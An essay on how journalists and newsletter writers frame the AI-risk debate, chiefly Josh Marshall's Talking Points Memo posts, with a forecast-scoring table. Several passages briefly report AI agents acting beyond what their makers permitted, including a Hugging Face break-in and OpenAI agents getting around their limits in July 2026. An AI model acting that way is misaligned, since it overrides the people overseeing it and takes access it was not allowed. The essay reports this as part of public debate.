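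He thought few opponents of the "doomers" were really optimists about AI. He argued that most of them, whom he called "normalizers", doubted that superintelligence was coming at all. Some worry about biased algorithms, some want to get rich from startups, and some complain that the press is too kind to founders or too cruel to them. But they are having the same arguments about AI that they had about cryptocurrency, the metaverse and social media. On this view, the real division is between people who take superintelligence seriously and people who don't.

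Yglesias made this point eight months before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on AI as a normal technology. Unlike the two-camp story, his point explains how a venture capitalist and a critic of racist algorithms can oppose each other on every policy and still dismiss talk of extinction for the same reason.

He was less fair to accelerationists. He reserved the term "true accelerationists" for people who yearn to see machines suppress humanity, which comes close to Guillaume Verdon's view but not to Andreessen's. Yglesias defined accelerationism by its most extreme members after asking readers not to judge safety advocates that way. "Normalizer" has problems too. It is another label chosen by someone outside the group, and it covers people with almost nothing else in common, though it isn't an insult.

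### Not knowing whom to trust

Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who usually writes about American politics, spent about a month publicly trying to decide what he thought about AI. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published on 17 September, he told readers that he was not qualified to settle the questions and could only try to educate himself and frame the issues.

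In Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, Marshall begins by doubting nearly everyone, though he refuses to dismiss safety concerns. He gives two financial reasons why leading laboratories might like a slowdown. It would help preserve their lead over competitors, and it would let them earn money from existing models instead of paying for risky research just before they sell shares to the public. He also distrusts the rationalists, because they spend so much time imagining extinction and, he thinks, know so little about the sciences that study intelligence.

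His method for reading about AI agents is worth copying. He noticed that even experts describe what an agent "wanted" or "planned", and that such words affect how alarming a story sounds, so he ignored them and asked only what the program had done. He concluded that agents often do things their makers neither predict nor permit. He compared the problem to writing a contract, since a clever person can obey every clause and still defeat its purpose. Nobody has to settle whether software has desires to see why that would be dangerous. But the method leaves out motive, which investigators looked for in the Hugging Face attack because agents trying to pass a test call for different precautions from agents trying to steal.

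In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published in Talking Points Memo on 6 October, Marshall coined the term "REL nexus" for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists. He argued that their fears belonged to a set of beliefs much older than today's language models, and so couldn't have come from evidence about those models.

That is true, but it can count in favour of the beliefs. Someone who predicts an event before seeing any sign of it can't have adjusted the theory to fit. Safety advocates had warned for years that a system might get around its makers' limits while pursuing a harmless goal, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did so. The advocates deserve some credit for that prediction, but not for the further inference from a break-in to extinction. Marshall himself conceded that some people are good at foreseeing distant developments, as physicists were when they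 realized where relativity might lead.

Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* recounts its writer's reaction to a RAND Corporation report on AI that a friend sent him. The report advised testing new systems before building or releasing them and letting public institutions make the decisions, which he found sensible. But he wrote that its footnotes overwhelmingly cited Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and institutes close to them. He called this a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem" and admitted that he didn't know who the reliable narrators were.

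Marshall was right to check the footnotes. If a report cites 50 works by people who all learned from one another, its citations may amount to one opinion repeated 50 times. That would be a reason to look for independent evidence, but it wouldn't show that the opinion is garbage. Marshall compared the report's advice to the way governments treat munitions and nuclear power, and that comparison doesn't depend on Bostrom. If the advice can be justified without the cited works, the weak footnotes matter less than he thought.

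Less than six hours after that post, Marshall had found a candidate. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* recommended an interview with David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the team that explained new models and their risks to outsiders. Robinson was not a programmer and didn't come from the rationalist world. According to Marshall, he had joined in 2023 sceptical of predictions of both triumph and doom, but after three years he could no longer be sure that the catastrophic warnings were wrong. He wanted governments to regulate advanced AI much as they regulate nuclear power or aviation.

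Marshall found this "eminently reasonable", but he also wondered whether anyone can work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. The worry is fair, but if he pressed it, he could never find the narrator he wanted, because outsiders haven't seen the systems and any long-serving insider would be open to the same doubt. Readers can avoid this problem by relying less on narrators. For example, they could compare the four published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in without deciding whose philosophy to trust.

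### Newsletters that state their own view

Some specialist writers tell readers what they believe, so that readers can allow for it, instead of claiming to stand in the middle. Transformer, the Tarbell Center's newsletter, does this in its editorial standards. Its staff see a "non-negligible chance" of radical change, but this commits them to very little as a forecast, since even a one-in-fifty chance is hard to neglect.

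Alexander commits himself to more by publishing numbers for the risk of extinction, which readers can hold him to. He also reprints opponents' arguments before answering them, which makes them harder to misstate. But he presents his letter to Pinker partly as an attack on Pinker's honour. This weakens the letter because readers may skip the arguments if they dislike the attack, or fail to check them if they enjoy it.

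Johnston, writing in the newsletter Model Republic, accepts that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism", including the well-funded groups on his own side. He then spends the article scrutinizing the industry's side, and he can reasonably say that fewer people had looked there. But he also suggests that some tabloid articles attacking safety advocates "look as if they may have been planted". An editor applying equal skepticism would ask whether Johnston would write the same about articles praising those advocates.

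Narayanan and Kapoor are just as open about their opposing view, and have named predictions that would count against it. These writers disagree about almost everything, but their regular readers know what each of them thinks, which is often harder to work out from an article that presents itself as neutral.

### A view or a pose?

A writer who says that the truth lies between the camps may have weighed the evidence, or may only want to look wise. Asking for forecasts is one way to find out. Suppose four commentators give the probability of two events, and the first event happens but the second doesn't. One common way to score each forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

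| Commentator | First event (happened) | Second event (didn't) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always alarmed | 95% | 95% | 0.4525 |
| Always calm | 5% | 5% | 0.4525 |
| Always in the middle | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Judges each case | 80% | 10% | 0.025 |

The commentator who always says 50 percent beats both camps, which may be why the pose looks respectable. But nobody could have learned anything from those forecasts, because they were the same for an event that happened and one that didn't. The fourth commentator was also between the camps on both questions, but gave useful forecasts on both. Pinker made a related point when he declined the debate, suggesting that people bet on predictions they can check instead of on who persuades an audience.

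Most commentary contains no forecasts, so readers need other tests as well. They can ask whether an outlet makes claims that could prove wrong, corrects its errors, and discloses its funders. They can also check whether it calls each camp by a name the camp accepts and whether it is equally skeptical of both camps' motives. The table applies these tests to AFP's guide and Marshall's posts.

| Test | AFP | Talking Points Memo |
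|---|---|---|
| Claims that could prove wrong | Several about people and companies, none about how dangerous AI is | A few, such as whom the RAND report cites |
| Correction | Repeated a doubtful account of Sam Altman's dismissal | Revised his thinking in public, once on the same day |
| Funding | No disclosure in the guide | Sells memberships and links to a page on its finances |
| Names | "Accelerationists", but also "doomers" | "Weirdos", "dorks" and "REL nexus" |
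| Equal doubt | Mostly | Doubts laboratories and rationalists more than opponents of regulation |

AFP sounds more neutral, but Marshall does better at responding to evidence, which matters most. AFP still presented Altman's dismissal as a coup over safety long after the evidence had turned against that account. Marshall insulted the people he was writing about, but he kept reading, told his audience what had changed his mind, and warned them that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". (ERL was his earlier abbreviation for the same movements.) Readers can discount rude names more easily than they can spot a mistake in a calm account.

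A reader can question both camps equally and still end up more suspicious of one. They should ask what Geoffrey Hinton and Jensen Huang each stood to gain from being believed, and can accept that the head of a chipmaker had more at stake than a retired professor. The term "AI safety" also flatters one side, because it implies that anyone on the other side is against safety. A writer can avoid that implication by describing what people want, as in "people who want governments to license large AI models".

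A writer can pass all these tests and still be wrong about AI. The tests help identify writers who would notice if they were wrong, including some who belong to a camp.

### Who sets the question

A deeper objection to taking a middle position is that other people have chosen the two extremes that define it. If the loudest participants argue about whether AI will kill everyone, a moderate will end up saying that it might. Meanwhile, hardly anyone asks who owns the data centres or whether schools should use chatbots. In Robert Entman's example of the Gulf War, negotiation dropped out of the debate in the same way.

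The summary of Ball's essay in Prospect describes AI's destruction of humanity as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". On this view, even a sceptical article about extinction helps the industry, because it keeps readers' attention on a subject the industry chose.

The history doesn't fit this view, because Marshall, who likes the people behind the warnings no better than Ball does, found that their beliefs were older than the language models the industry sells. It also doesn't matter much who raised a question if the answer could affect everyone. An editor who ignored extinction because Amodei talks about it would still be letting Amodei decide what the magazine covered.

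The objection is right about omissions, and the best of these writers avoided them by asking different questions. Yglesias asked whether people believe superintelligence is coming. Marshall asked who should be making the decisions, which can't be settled by calling someone a "doomer" or an "accelerationist". He thought everyone could at least agree that the companies were behaving recklessly, and that it made little difference to policy whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the teams building it are just sloppy.

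He was right that inspections and safety tests make sense in both cases. But better procedures may be enough if the problem is sloppy teams, whereas if the technology itself is dangerous, even a careful team could cause a catastrophe, and governments might have to stop some of the work. To choose between those policies, somebody has to find out whether the danger comes from the teams or the technology, which is what the camps were arguing about.
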